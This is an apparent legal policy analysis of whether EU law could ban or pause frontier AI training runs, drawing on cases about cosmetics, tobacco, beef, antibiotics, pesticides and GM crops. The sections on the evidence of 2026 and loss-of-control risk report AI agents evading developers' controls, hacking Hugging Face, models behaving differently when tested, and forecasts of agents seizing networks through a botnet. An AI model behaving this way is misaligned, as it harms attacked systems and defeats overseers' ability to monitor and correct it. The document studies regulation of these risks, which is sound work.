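| Directive on the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms, 2009 | Work in laboratories and closed industrial plants | Article 192, on the environment |

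The cosmetics rules most resemble a training ban combined with a market ban. The 2003 amendment required member states to prohibit both the sale of cosmetics tested on animals and the "performance on their territory" of such tests. The ban on testing finished products took effect in September 2004 and the ban on testing ingredients in 2009. For three kinds of toxicity test with no alternative in sight, the sales ban applied only from 2013. The current rules, in the chapter *Animal Testing* of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1223/2009* (2009), keep both prohibitions.

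France voted against the amendment in the Council, as the European Parliament's *Cosmetic products* (2003) records, and then sued. The French industry earned half its turnover from exports and feared falling behind foreign competitors. In *France v Parliament and Council* (2005), case C-244/03, France made five complaints, which concerned legal certainty, the freedom to pursue a trade, precaution, proportionality and discrimination. It did not argue that the EU had used the wrong treaty article. The European Court of Justice dismissed the action without ruling on any of the complaints, because France had challenged the new bans but not the clause that repealed the previous sales ban, and the two could not be separated. Donnellan (2007), in *Animal Testing in Cosmetics*, wrote that the Court "upheld" the amendment, which is too strong because nobody has tested the amendment's legal basis.

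Advocate General Geelhoed (2005), in *French Republic v European Parliament and Council of the European Union*, discussed the merits in case the Court disagreed with him on admissibility. He noted that the Commission had based its proposal on the predecessor of Article 114. According to Donnellan, he concluded that the testing ban applied even where a company intended to export the product. He was interpreting the text of the ban and was not asked whether the treaty allowed it.

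The EU's ban on selling cosmetics tested on animals also protects its ban on the testing itself. In 2016 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered cosmetic ingredients that companies had tested on animals outside the EU to sell products in other countries. According to its press release, *EU law protects the EU market from cosmetic products containing ingredients* (2016), the EU may keep products with such ingredients off its market if the companies use the test results to prove that the products are safe. EUbusiness reported the Court's reasoning that companies could otherwise get around the prohibitions by testing outside the EU. A ban on selling AI models would protect a ban on training them in the same way.

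All these cosmetics tests, however, were done to bring a product to market. The 2003 rules covered tests carried out "in order to meet the requirements of this Directive", not open-ended research.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) on laboratory animals reaches further because it covers basic research, which need not aim at any product. It prohibits experiments on great apes and experiments that cause severe, lasting pain that cannot be relieved, unless a member state invokes the narrow safeguard clause that applies in each case. A national authority must authorise every project in advance, after an ethical evaluation. This requirement resembles the conditional pause, although the decision stays at national level.

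To connect the directive with the market, its preamble states that differences between national rules could create barriers to trade in products whose development involves animal experiments, and that differences in how laboratories must house and care for animals help to distort the market. Article 2 adds a free-movement clause, under which a country that keeps stricter rules may not block animals bred in another member state, or products developed with them, if the breeder or developer complied with the directive.

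For basic research this explanation is rather strained. A biologist who studies the brains of mice and publishes the results may never contribute to a product that crosses a border. The better justification is that the same breeders supply both universities and drug companies, and the same laboratories often do both basic and commercial research. The EU's clinical trials regulation of 2014 offers some further support. It rests on Article 114 and an article on the safety of medicines, and it covers trials that university hospitals run with no plan to sell a drug. But both laws mainly regulate how research is done, whereas a training ban would end a whole class of it. The Court does not appear to have ruled on whether Article 114 supports the animals directive.

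REACH, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), comes closest to banning production outright. Its preamble cites the predecessor of Article 114. Under Article 67, in the title *Restrictions on the manufacturing, placing on the market and use*, nobody may manufacture, sell or use a listed substance, such as asbestos fibres, except as the restriction on it permits. The article also applies to a company that makes a listed substance only for use in its own factory.

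Article 67 exempts scientific research and development. Research aimed at products or processes is exempt only if the list of restrictions provides for it, and the list may cap the exempt quantity. These exemptions, like the AI Act's research exclusions, may reflect only a policy choice. Drafters could copy this structure and cap computing power instead of quantity.

### Why genetic engineering has two legal bases

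The law on genetically modified organisms gives opponents of a training ban their best example. The EU based Directive 2009/41, which covers modified micro-organisms kept behind physical or biological barriers, on the environmental article rather than Article 114. Users must assess the risk and assign the work to one of four classes, and work in the two most dangerous classes may not start without an authority's consent. This looks very much like the conditional pause, which would also require experts to get permission before doing dangerous work in a closed facility.

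Directive 2001/18, on releasing genetically modified organisms into the environment and selling them, rests on the internal-market article, now Article 114, and guarantees free circulation to products that comply. A challenger could argue that the legislature understood that Article 114 covers what leaves the laboratory and that rules on what stays inside need a different legal basis.

The division is less neat than that, because a whole part of the 2001 directive regulates field trials, including those run purely for research, and these rules also rest on the internal-market article. In the 2000 tobacco case, the French government cited the directive's earlier version as one of several harmonising laws that combined health protection with free movement and whose validity nobody had challenged. The EU could also choose the environmental article, Article 192, for laboratory work because an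 escaped microbe is an obvious environmental danger, but it is much less clear that this article would fit AI.

The comparison does show that containment matters. A modified crop in an open field can spread pollen to a neighbour's harvest and so affect cross-border trade, whereas a microbe in a sealed room can do so only if containment fails. The more likely a model is to get out of the company that trained it, the more its training resembles a field trial, and the easier it is to connect that training to the market.

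### The EU's own powers over research

The treaty's separate title on research does not appear to exclude a training ban under Article 114, because it offers no alternative legal basis for one. Articles 179 to 182 TFEU commit the EU to a "European research area" in which researchers, knowledge and technology circulate freely. The EU pursues this aim mostly through multi-year spending programmes, which fund research and help national governments coordinate their own. Article 182(5) also allows the EU to legislate where necessary to bring the research area about, but banning a kind of research would be an odd way to do that.

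An opponent could argue that the research title nevertheless limits what the EU may do elsewhere. Under Article 4(3), the EU's use of its research competence "shall not result in Member States being prevented from exercising theirs". In most shared fields, by contrast, national governments lose the power to act once the EU has legislated. If Germany wanted to pay for a very large training run on a public supercomputer, an EU ban would stop it. Article 179(3) also requires all EU activities in the area of research to follow the title's rules.

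Neither provision is likely to block the use of Article 114. Article 4(3) applies when the EU exercises its research competence, but the EU adopts harmonising laws under its internal market competence, which Article 4(2) lists separately. Article 180 lists the "activities" in the research title as programmes, international cooperation, the spreading of results and the training of researchers. A safety rule that also binds scientists is not one of these. The laboratory animals directive already restricts what publicly funded researchers may do.

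Article 189, on space policy, expressly excludes harmonisation of national laws, but the research articles in the same title contain no such exclusion. Even for space, the Commission proposed an EU Space Act under Article 114 in June 2025, evidently believing that it could still regulate the market in space services. The research title therefore gives a challenger an argument about a training ban's centre of gravity, which would lie outside the internal market if the ban's main aim and content were to decide what science Europe pursues. Academic freedom is a separate objection that applies whatever legal basis the EU chooses.

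### Whether models leak and laboratories move

Even a very large file of weights can cross a border in hours. In March 2023, people posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with selected researchers. In January 2024, Mistral confirmed that an early customer's employee had leaked a version of one of Mistral's models. These incidents suggest that weights spread more easily than cigarettes, which smugglers have to carry in lorries.

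Both leaks, however, involved models that the developer had already given to outsiders. They are weaker evidence about a company that keeps the weights on its own servers. Thieves might still take the weights, but a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group would probably use a stolen model rather than sell it. Such use would be a grave security problem but would not circumvent a ban on placing models on the market. The Commission would need evidence that leaked models were likely to end up in commercial products in Europe.

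A challenger would add that the weights of a model trained in California can leak into Europe as easily as those of a model trained in Finland. Germany made the same point about cigarettes and lost, because the Court thought production in the EU would increase the risk of fraud. Training in the EU might add little to the risk of leaks today, since most leading developers work elsewhere. It would add more if the gigafactories planned under the EU's industrial policy attracted frontier training, and this would strengthen the legal case for restricting such training.

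The other claim is that laboratories would move from strict member states to lenient ones. The Court accepted a similar claim about sports events in 2000, but a laboratory can rent machines in another member state without moving. The argument is also weakened because weights are easy to transfer, so a company in a strict member state can buy access to a model trained in a lenient one.

A laboratory that can leave Austria for Finland can probably also leave for the United States, but this does not defeat the argument under Article 114. The titanium dioxide directive applied only to factories within the Community, and the Court was concerned with differences between national laws there, not with competition from abroad. Departures from Europe matter more to whether a ban would achieve its safety aim. Supporters should still be careful with the word "relocation", because if they predict that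 companies would move easily, opponents can reply that a common ban would only send them further away.

There is little evidence for the forecasts so far, because no country has adopted a training ban that companies could have moved to escape. Contracts for computing power, plans for data-centre sites and developers' statements about where they would train would all be better evidence than a general assertion that AI has no borders.

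### Training for release in the EU

Suppose a developer in Paris trains a model above the threshold to sell to European companies. If the EU also has a valid market ban, that ban covers the sale of the model to those customers, and the *British American Tobacco* judgment supports banning its production as well. The strongest objection is that the training ban would be superfluous, because few companies would pay to train a model they could not sell.

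Some developers might train a model they were banned from releasing, in the hope that the EU would soon lift the ban or that they could release the model in disguise. Ease of enforcement is a better reason to ban training itself. In 2002 the Court accepted that stopping production dealt with fraud "at source" and did so more efficiently than stronger border controls could. Inspectors can find a large data centre far more easily than they can identify every copy of a model inside other companies' software.

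Without a market ban, the EU would have to rely on the *Titanium Dioxide* judgment. That argument would be respectable if several member states had imposed different limits on training and the costs were measurable. The result would still be odd, because a French developer could not train a model that an American developer could train at home and sell in Paris. The Court might accept this, since production rules often don't apply to imports. But it would be hard to explain how such a law improved the market for models.

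### Training in the EU for release abroad

Now suppose that the Paris developer offers the model only to customers in the United States. This closely resembles the case of cigarettes made for export, and the strength of the argument depends on how the model is released. If the developer publishes the weights, a release in the United States is in practice also a release in the EU, because anybody in Europe can download them more easily than they could re-import cigarettes.

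If the developer keeps the weights and sells access over the internet, it can refuse European customers. Some would get around the block by hiding their location, and others would buy American software that includes the model. European businesses that had grown used to frontier models might look for these workarounds, just as the Court expected smokers to look for stronger cigarettes. A developer could argue that effective customer checks would solve the problem, but Germany's similar argument about border checks failed.

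A training ban could therefore probably cover exports if it accompanied a market ban. Without a market ban, a ban on training for foreign customers would have little to do with trade between member states, and the treaty's article on external trade might fit better. British American Tobacco is of limited help with that choice. The Court held that the legislature was wrong to cite the trade article as a second legal basis, because the export aim was secondary. The mistake was harmless because it had not made the legislative procedure irregular.

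### Training for internal use only

Internal use covers very different situations. In one, the company sells what it makes with a prohibited model, which might be software or drugs. It might also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. A company could then train a model far above the threshold, distil it into one just below the threshold, and lawfully sell the smaller model.

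Distillation of this kind would defeat the purpose of the market ban, so a rule against it fits the circumvention argument well. Selling software or drugs made with an internal model is a harder case, because the market ban prohibits the sale of a model, not the sale of everything a model helps produce. The competition argument is more promising here. If Finland allowed such internal models and Austria did not, an Austrian software company would face higher production costs than its Finnish competitor, as pigment factories did under stricter waste rules. REACH shows that the legislature is willing to restrict the internal use of a dangerous input.

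In the other situation, no product or service depends on the model. The company or university trains it to study it, and perhaps to learn how to build a better one. The model is not sold, so there are no sales rules to circumvent and no customers to compete for. Only the risk of a leak connects it with the market. A later model might reach customers, but if several successors separate the experimental model from an eventual product, the link looks like the "remote and indirect" effects that the Court rejected in 2000. The closest precedent is the laboratory animals directive, whose legal basis is untested.

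The argument under Article 114 fails most clearly for models that are not yet on the market. This is awkward for supporters of a pause, because von der Leyen's concern in September was with models that improve themselves, and a laboratory can work on these for a long time before it sells anything.

A drafter could narrow the gap by connecting the ban with the market and making the developer prove that no connection exists:

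"No person shall carry out in the Union a training run that exceeds the threshold in Annex I, unless that person shows that neither the resulting model, nor any model derived from it, nor any product or service made with it, will be placed on the Union market."

The original draft is open to challenge because it declares the developer's intention to sell irrelevant. This version treats a sale as the normal outcome, which is realistic because training runs cost so much that few organisations would pay for one without hoping for a return. The exception would still be hard to police, because a company can sincerely plan to keep a model private and then change its mind once it sees what the model can do.

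That difficulty gives supporters their best argument against an exception. As with the tobacco advertising ban that covered local newspapers, the legislature could say that a narrower rule would have uncertain limits. But those newspapers were on sale, so the Court would have to extend its reasoning to cover a model that its maker never offers to anyone.

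## What the precautionary principle can and cannot justify

The precautionary principle allows authorities to act against a serious risk before science has settled whether it is real or how large it is. It would help the EU defend a pause that the treaty already allows, because a court would expect less proof of danger. But it cannot supply the link with the internal market that Article 114 requires, so the case under that article remains weakest for training that never leads to a sale.

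### From environmental policy to other risks

The TFEU names the precautionary principle only in Article 191(2), as one of the foundations of EU environmental policy, and does not define it. The EU courts extended it beyond environmental policy by reading several treaty provisions together. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) reasoned that environmental policy aims partly to protect human health, that the EU must integrate environmental requirements into its other policies, and that health protection forms part of all EU policies. It concluded that the principle also covered a farming regulation meant to keep antibiotics effective in people.

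The Court of Justice linked the precautionary principle to Article 114 in *Pillbox 38 (UK) Ltd v The Secretary of State for Health* (2016), a case about electronic cigarettes. It listed Article 114(3), which requires a high level of protection, among the provisions that oblige the EU legislature to take precautions.

*Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) observes that the principle now extends to public health and consumer safety. Those categories fit some AI risks better than others. A model that helped an amateur make a pathogen would plainly endanger health. AI agents that attacked banks might cause mainly financial losses, and the leading cases do not concern purely economic harm. Article 114(3) mentions safety as well as health, so the EU could argue that the principle covers these attacks too, but drafters would do better to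 explain what attacks by AI agents could do to hospitals and power supplies.

The main official guidance is the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), which the Council requested in April 1999. Under this guidance, scientists describe a risk and the remaining uncertainty, and politicians decide how much risk society should accept. Precaution does not always require a law, because funding research or warning the public may be enough. A total ban may be excessive in one case and the only possible response in another. The Commission also wanted authorities to consider a minority scientific view if its supporters were credible and reputable, which matters for AI safety because the field is so divided.

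### A principle that guides existing powers

The precautionary principle governs how the EU uses its existing powers but does not create new ones. Under the principle of conferral, the EU has only the powers its treaties give it, and these do not include a general power to protect the public. If uncertainty about a danger were enough to authorise legislation, the EU would have that general power. The European Commission accepted this limit in its communication on the precautionary principle, where it stated that the guidelines in no way modify the treaty.

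The courts have also treated legal basis and precaution as separate issues. In *Alpharma* the Court of First Instance addressed the legal basis of the antibiotics ban before precaution, and applied the usual test of objective factors such as aim and content. In *Pillbox* the Court of Justice first noted that national rules on e-cigarettes differed and were likely to obstruct trade in a growing market. It then cited an international decision on tobacco control, and only after that the health risks that called for precaution. The company had not disputed the legal basis, which the Court upheld the same day in *Philip Morris Brands SARL and Others v Secretary of State for Health*.

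Precaution can still help an authority meet the conditions of a power it already has. When the Commission banned exports of British beef in 1996, it relied on two veterinary directives that let it respond to a disease "likely to constitute a serious hazard". Uncertain evidence of danger can satisfy a condition of that kind. The condition in Article 114 concerns the market, and evidence about frontier models, however alarming, does not show that national laws differ or that a common rule would help trade.

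Ferri, in *The 'Antechamber' of Emergencies*, calls the precautionary principle a general principle of EU law and thinks it could become a decisive tool for managing emergencies. But Ferri also notes that the treaties contain various provisions that lawyers associate with emergency powers. Those provisions would be unnecessary if the principle conferred powers by itself. Leonelli, in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, treats the principle as an inner limit on the EU institutions' discretion, which presupposes that they already have discretion.

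The best textual argument for a wider reading is the Court of Justice's statement in Pillbox that the legislature "was required to act" once it learned of serious scientific information about possible risks. Supporters might say that a duty to act implies a power to act. But the Court derived the duty from provisions on how the EU should define and carry out its policies, so the duty applies within those policies. One of those provisions is in the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which expressly creates no new powers.

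Campaigners could also use the principle against a law they considered too weak, for example by attacking the AI Act's exclusion of research before release. In a 2019 case discussed in *Fact or Fiction*, the Court tested the EU's pesticide regulation against the principle and upheld it. Even a successful challenge would only remove the faulty provision, and the legislature would still need a legal basis for any replacement.

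Uncertainty about a danger can, however, indirectly help justify the use of Article 114 by leading governments to adopt different rules. Several member states banned British beef in March 1996 before the Commission did. Denmark prohibited an antibiotic that EU rules still authorised. Some states treated e-cigarettes as medicines, others prohibited them, and others left them unregulated. In each case, the same scientific dispute gave governments a reason for precaution and led to differences in national rules that obstructed trade. The dangers of frontier training are also disputed, but governments have so far not adopted different rules on it.

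### The evidence behind five precautionary measures

#### British beef

In March 1996 the British government's scientific advisers reported ten cases of a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in people under 42. They had no direct evidence of a link with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"), but thought the most likely explanation was earlier exposure to BSE. Two days later the EU's veterinary committee concluded that nobody could prove that BSE passed to humans. It recommended stricter handling of carcasses, such as keeping spinal cord away from meat.

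The Commission went further on 27 March, temporarily banning all exports of British cattle, beef and derived products. The ban included exports outside the EU, so that goods could not reach other member states through non-EU countries. According to the Court of Justice's *United Kingdom v Commission* (1998), case C-180/96, the decision provided for an inspection within weeks, fortnightly reports from the UK government and a review once scientists had studied the new information.

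The Court upheld the ban. According to the summary of the judgment on the legal database Lexploria, the uncertainty was great enough that the Commission did not have to wait until the seriousness of the risks became fully apparent. In a parallel case, C-157/96, the Court of Justice added that the Commission had acted out of concern about transmission and not mainly to calm the public. An AI measure would need a similar record showing concern about the risk itself, since public alarm about AI would not be a sufficient purpose.

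#### Antibiotics in animal feed

For decades farmers gave livestock small doses of antibiotics to speed growth. In December 1998 the Council banned this use of four antibiotics, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. Scientists feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to people, but nobody had proved the link.

The evidence for an EU ban on virginiamycin looked weak, according to *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002). Denmark, which had already banned it, admitted that its doctors did not yet use the related human drugs and that there was no acute threat. The EU's animal nutrition committee found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and thought the data did not justify a ban. When Denmark sent a new study on live rats, the committee replied that it contained nothing new. The Council still adopted the ban as an interim measure,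 to be reconsidered after further research.

The Court of First Instance dismissed Pfizer's challenge (T-13/99) in 2002. It accepted that politicians may depart from a scientific committee's advice if they give reasons "of a scientific level at least commensurate with" that advice. It gave weight to the fact that antibiotic resistance is virtually irreversible. Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002) reproduces the press release in which the court insisted that scientists advise the public authority, which makes the decision.

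The companion case, *Alpharma*, may be more useful for AI. The Council had banned another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, without an opinion on that product from the committee. The court allowed this because the institutions already knew enough about other antibiotics of the same kind to ban from feed all those that doctors also used. The EU could similarly argue that tests of existing frontier models justify rules for the next ones, if it can explain why they belong to the same class.

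#### A fungicide with a favourable assessment

*Gowan* (C-77/09), decided in 2010, concerned fenarimol, a fungicide used on grapes and apples. The United Kingdom assessed it for the EU and favoured approval. A further study on fish showed no unacceptable risk, and in October 2004 the Commission's staff recommended approval for ten years. Several member states still worried that the substance might disrupt hormones. The Commission shortened the proposed period to seven years and then to 18 months, and excluded the crops that made up the manufacturer's main market.

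The Court of Justice upheld the restriction, as InforMEA, a portal for environmental law, records. It held that a favourable scientific assessment does not bind the Commission when it decides how to manage the risk. A scientific committee had considered the fungicide's effects on male fertility in rats relevant to humans, and international guidelines for testing hormonal effects were still being written. AI evaluators similarly have no agreed test for whether people could keep control of a more capable model.

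The Regulatory Review's *European Court of Justice Fails to Scrutinize Precautionary Principle* criticises the judges for accepting the Commission's appeal to precaution without asking whether the Commission had done its analysis properly. The criticism has force, because little besides the governments' unease changed as the approval period went from ten years to 18 months. But the approval was short so that regulators would review it soon, and a long restriction based on the same evidence would have been harder to defend.

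#### Insecticides and bees

In 2013 the Commission restricted three neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides, after the European Food Safety Authority had identified high risks to honeybees from some uses and gaps in the data on others. Farmers could no longer use them on many crops that attract bees. Bayer argued that the authorities should have waited for better guidance on assessing such risks. The General Court rejected its challenge in 2018 (T-429/13). The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in 2021 (C-499/18 P), holding that the precautionary principle does not require regulators to carry out an exhaustive assessment, or to wait merely because further studies are under way.

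On the day of the 2018 ruling, the General Court also annulled most of the restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, in a case brought by BASF. It did so because the Commission had not examined the costs and benefits of acting, as it had promised to do in its communication of 2000. The courts require the Commission to follow the communication, although they do not treat it as legislation.

#### Electronic cigarettes

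The 2014 tobacco directive limited the nicotine in e-cigarette liquid to 20 milligrams per millilitre, banned most cross-border advertising and required manufacturers to notify authorities six months before selling a product. In a report, the World Health Organization called the devices "an evolving frontier, filled with promise and threat". It identified some risks from nicotine but could not confirm or reject the fear that e-cigarettes led people to start smoking.

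The Court of Justice upheld the rules. Parliament and the Council had added them during negotiations, so the Commission's impact assessment did not cover them, but the Court said that such an assessment does not bind the legislature. It noted that the institutions had consulted experts and the industry before deciding.

The WHO report cited in the judgment appeared in September 2014, after the legislature had adopted the directive in April, which suggests that the review was lenient. In *Alpharma*, by contrast, the Court of First Instance had said that judges should assess a measure on the information that was or should have been available when the institutions adopted it, so defenders of a moratorium should not count on evidence that arrives later.

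### The rules that follow from the cases

The EU must obtain a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allow before it acts. The Court of First Instance required advice that met standards of "excellence, independence and transparency", and said that institutions may do without their own expert committee only in exceptional cases. The assessment need not be complete, since precaution would be pointless if it applied only after the uncertainty had gone.

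The risk must have some support in the available data. The same court excluded measures that rest on "mere conjecture" or aim at zero risk. It described risk in terms of both the probability and the severity of harm, so a small chance of grave and irreversible harm can justify action when the same chance of minor harm would not.

A precautionary measure is provisional, but its duration depends more on what is known about the risk than on a fixed period. The European Commission says that a measure may last as long as the data remain inconclusive and society considers the risk too high. The beef ban shows that this can take years. Limited exports resumed from Northern Ireland in 1998 and from the rest of the United Kingdom in 1999, but the special restrictions ended only in 2006. The fixed six-month periods in the conditional pause would be stricter than the case law requires, but they would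 force the authority to review the evidence regularly.

Regulators must also review a measure as knowledge grows. Under another judgment summarised by Lexploria, the institutions must amend the law if new information changes the perception of a risk or shows that milder rules can contain it. A training ban would therefore be vulnerable to legal challenge if it had no review clause, or if the clause led to no research. The authority would need to pay for studies or require developers to carry them out, because a review needs new evidence to do more than repeat the original assessment.

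The burden of proof depends on the type of measure. A prior-approval system treats a product as dangerous until the company shows otherwise, as with medicines and pesticides. The conditional pause would treat large training runs the same way. EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, warns that the EU must decide case by case whether to shift the burden and cannot do so for all products. In September 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that AI companies have to prove their services are safe to operate in the EU, according to The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*. The AI Act, however, does not require developers to get approval before training or releasing a general-purpose model.

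These rules apply more strictly to some of the three model measures than to others. Most of the cases concerned Commission or Council decisions under an existing law, and the fipronil ruling shows that judges can review such decisions strictly. Parliament and the Council have more freedom when they legislate, so courts would review the evidence for a training ban written into a law less strictly than the evidence for a later decision to suspend a particular run. But the suspension would probably have better evidence behind it, because an authority could test the developer's existing models first.

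### The evidence of 2026

The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the closest thing AI has to the WHO report on e-cigarettes. Its second edition, published in February 2026, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The experts concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for this but were improving in relevant areas, and they disagreed about how likely loss of control was. They also reported that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes reassuring test results less reliable.

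A court could not dismiss such a review as conjecture. Like the evidence in Pillbox, it mixes known facts with open disputes. But the experts surveyed a whole field and did not assess what would happen if Europe allowed or prohibited training above a particular threshold. The review also does not cover the incidents that occurred in the months after they finished.

Those incidents give the EU more concrete evidence. Uuk reports that in November Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, referred to a hack by "rogue OpenAI agents" of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and expected more such incidents. The open letter to EU leaders that month said that capable systems had attacked European computer systems in loss-of-control incidents. Because the letter came from campaigners, the Commission would need logs and technical findings to support it.

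The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic may produce records of the hazard. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor. The request itself is not evidence of a hazard, and a challenger could argue that the Commission asked because it did not know. But if several developers independently described agents that evaded their controls, the EU would have evidence from the people best placed to observe the hazard.

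Developers have also issued public warnings. On 12 September, Dario Amodei warned that in six to twelve months, groups of cooperating agents like those that had broken into Hugging Face might be able to seize control of the internet through a botnet, a lasting network of hijacked computers. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he put the cost at hundreds of billions of dollars. Amodei knows the technology well, but he runs a company that could gain if regulation burdened its rivals. A forecast in an essay also falls short of the independent advice that the courts expect.

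Such statements would be most useful to the EU if the company that made them sued. In Pillbox, the e-cigarette maker conceded that its products' liquid and vapour contained toxic substances. It had also told the Parliament in an open letter that a typical heavy smoker needed 18 to 24 milligrams of nicotine per millilitre, and the Court of Justice cited the letter to support the limit of 20 milligrams per millilitre. A developer that had called for a slowdown would similarly find it awkward to argue that there was no danger.

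The EU still lacks a formal assessment of large training runs. The AI Act's scientific panel, which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs, is the obvious body to write one. Uuk also reports that the AI Office briefed an advisory forum in November on capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, but a briefing does not weigh probabilities or describe what remains uncertain. Under *Pfizer*, the Commission could depart from the panel's opinion if it gave good reasons, but it would take a needless risk by not requesting one.

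### Whether loss of control is a hypothetical risk

A developer who challenged a moratorium would say that the risk of losing control of an AI system is hypothetical. No AI system has permanently escaped human control, so nobody can estimate the probability from past cases. Several steps separate an agent that breaks into one company's computers from a system that nobody can stop, and scientists have observed only some of those steps under test conditions. The International AI Safety Report judged that systems in early 2026 lacked the necessary abilities. The developer would argue that the EU was demanding zero risk, because developers cannot prove that a future model will never escape.

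The EU would reply that the courts have never required harm to have already occurred. Virginiamycin had not made a treatment fail in Denmark, where doctors did not yet use the related drugs. The Council acted on a plausible mechanism, some experiments and the risk of an outcome that would be nearly impossible to reverse. For AI, the EU could point to agents that acted outside their developers' control on real networks, models that behave differently when they detect a test, and the speed at which capabilities grow. *Gowan* suggests that the absence of an agreed test is a reason for caution and does not make a risk merely hypothetical.

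Whether the precautionary principle can justify a moratorium depends largely on how the law describes the hazard. If the recitals mention only human extinction, the challenger's answer is hard to refute with the available data. If they describe agents that evade their operators and damage computer systems, the EU can cite actual events and treat a permanent loss of control as the worst outcome of a known hazard. The Court would probably accept the second description, given the evidence as of late 2026 and how rarely judges overturn such assessments.

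The EU would still have to link the hazard to the rule by explaining why a training run above the threshold is more dangerous than one below it, and a challenger would look for incidents that involved smaller models. Evaluations of models of different sizes would be better evidence of this than any general warning. The EU could then set the threshold where dangerous abilities begin to appear, and move it when the results change. The test of necessity covers whether safeguards on the use of agents would work as well as a limit on training.

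### The halt on genetically modified crops

The EU has already tried a long precautionary pause on a new technology, and it went badly. From October 1998 to May 2004 it approved no new genetically modified organisms, although no law required the halt. In June 1999 five governments (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) declared they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing such products, and applications stalled at various stages of the procedure.

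In its communication, published in the middle of this period, the European Commission explained that under the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a state that acts on insufficient evidence must seek the missing information and review its measure within a reasonable time. It added that political priorities should not excuse long delays in the scientific work.

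The United States, Canada and Argentina brought complaints in 2003, and a WTO panel ruled largely in their favour in 2006. It found that the general halt had caused undue delay in the approval procedures, and that 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined had also suffered undue delay. The EU argued that the science was complex and still developing. The panel accepted that a state may be cautious, but held that it must still reach a decision. An authority that lacked evidence could refuse an application, or approve it with conditions, and reconsider later.

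The panel applied a different rule to bans that six member states had imposed on products the EU had already approved. EU scientific committees had assessed those products favourably, and the governments had no risk assessment of their own that supported the bans. Because there was enough evidence for a proper assessment, the governments could not rely on the exception for provisional measures either. The panel did not decide whether the products were safe or whether precaution is a general principle of international law.

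EU law sets similar limits on national bans. Dąbrowska's *GM Foods, Risk, Precaution and the Internal Market* discusses a 2003 ruling on Italy's temporary ban on foods from genetically modified maize. The Court of Justice accepted that precaution could support such a ban under a safeguard clause, but required a risk assessment as complete as the circumstances allowed. EU institutions can also lose in court if they delay. In 2013 the General Court held that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on an application, first made in 2001, to grow a modified maize.

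The WTO agreement in the crops dispute covers matters such as pests, diseases and contaminants in food, so it would not govern AI models, and the EU courts rarely annul an EU law for breaching WTO rules. But the dispute's practical lesson still applies to the conditional pause. If the authority left every application for a large training run unanswered while it waited for better science, it would repeat the ministers' mistake of 1999. Its position would be easier to defend if it refused an application by a fixed deadline, published the assessment behind the refusal and told the developer which evaluations could change the result.

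## Proportionality, subsidiarity and fundamental rights

Even with a sound legal basis, an EU law is invalid if it breaches the principles of proportionality or subsidiarity, both set out in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, or the Charter of Fundamental Rights. A challenger who lost the argument about Article 114 could still rely on any of these grounds in the same case. They matter most for the market ban, which has the strongest link with the internal market and is therefore the most likely to pass the Article 114 test.

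### How strictly the Court reviews legislation

Proportionality requires a measure to be suitable for its aim and to go no further than necessary. The Court of Justice also checks that the burdens are not excessive compared with the benefits. When Parliament and the Council make political or economic choices about a technically complex subject, the Court annuls the measure only if the choice is "manifestly inappropriate". A challenger cannot win merely by showing that a better law was available. According to the Court's judgment in *Pillbox v Secretary of State for Health* (2016), which concerned e-cigarettes, it also helps little to show that the Commission's impact assessment considered only a less restrictive measure.

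The legislature must nevertheless have enough information to make its choice. A 2020 road transport law required haulage companies to return each lorry to its home base every eight weeks, a rule that Parliament and the Council had added during negotiations. Seven member states challenged this law and other laws adopted with it. In October 2024 the Court upheld most of the package but annulled the return rule, because the legislature had not shown that it had enough information to assess whether the rule was proportionate (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court broadly confirms the validity of the Mobility Package*, 2024).

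Legislators who added a training ban to another bill in the weeks after an accident would run the same risk. Evidence that AI is dangerous would not be enough, because they would still not know how many training runs the ban would stop, what that would cost, or where developers would go instead.

### The second snus judgment

Swedish Match argued in 2004 that the EU lacked the power to ban snus, and lost. After the 2014 tobacco directive renewed the ban, the company went back to court to challenge how the EU had used that power. The New Nicotine Alliance, a charity, joined the case because it believed snus helped people stop smoking. The High Court in London asked the Court of Justice about six possible grounds of invalidity, which appear in *CJEU Case C-151/17 / Judgement*, an extract published by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. The Court of Justice rejected all six on 22 November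 2018.

Delhomme's *The Ban on Tobacco for Oral Use Upheld by the Court* recounts that the scientific evidence partly favoured the company. Everybody accepted that snus is less harmful than cigarettes, but nobody knew how far it helped smokers to quit, or how many young people would take it up if shops could sell it. Given that uncertainty, the Court held that keeping the ban was not manifestly inappropriate. Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe had recommended the same result in April, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-151/17* (2018). On necessity, the Court noted that the market for snus could grow and that the product was dangerous, especially to minors, and it gave health priority over the company's hoped-for sales.

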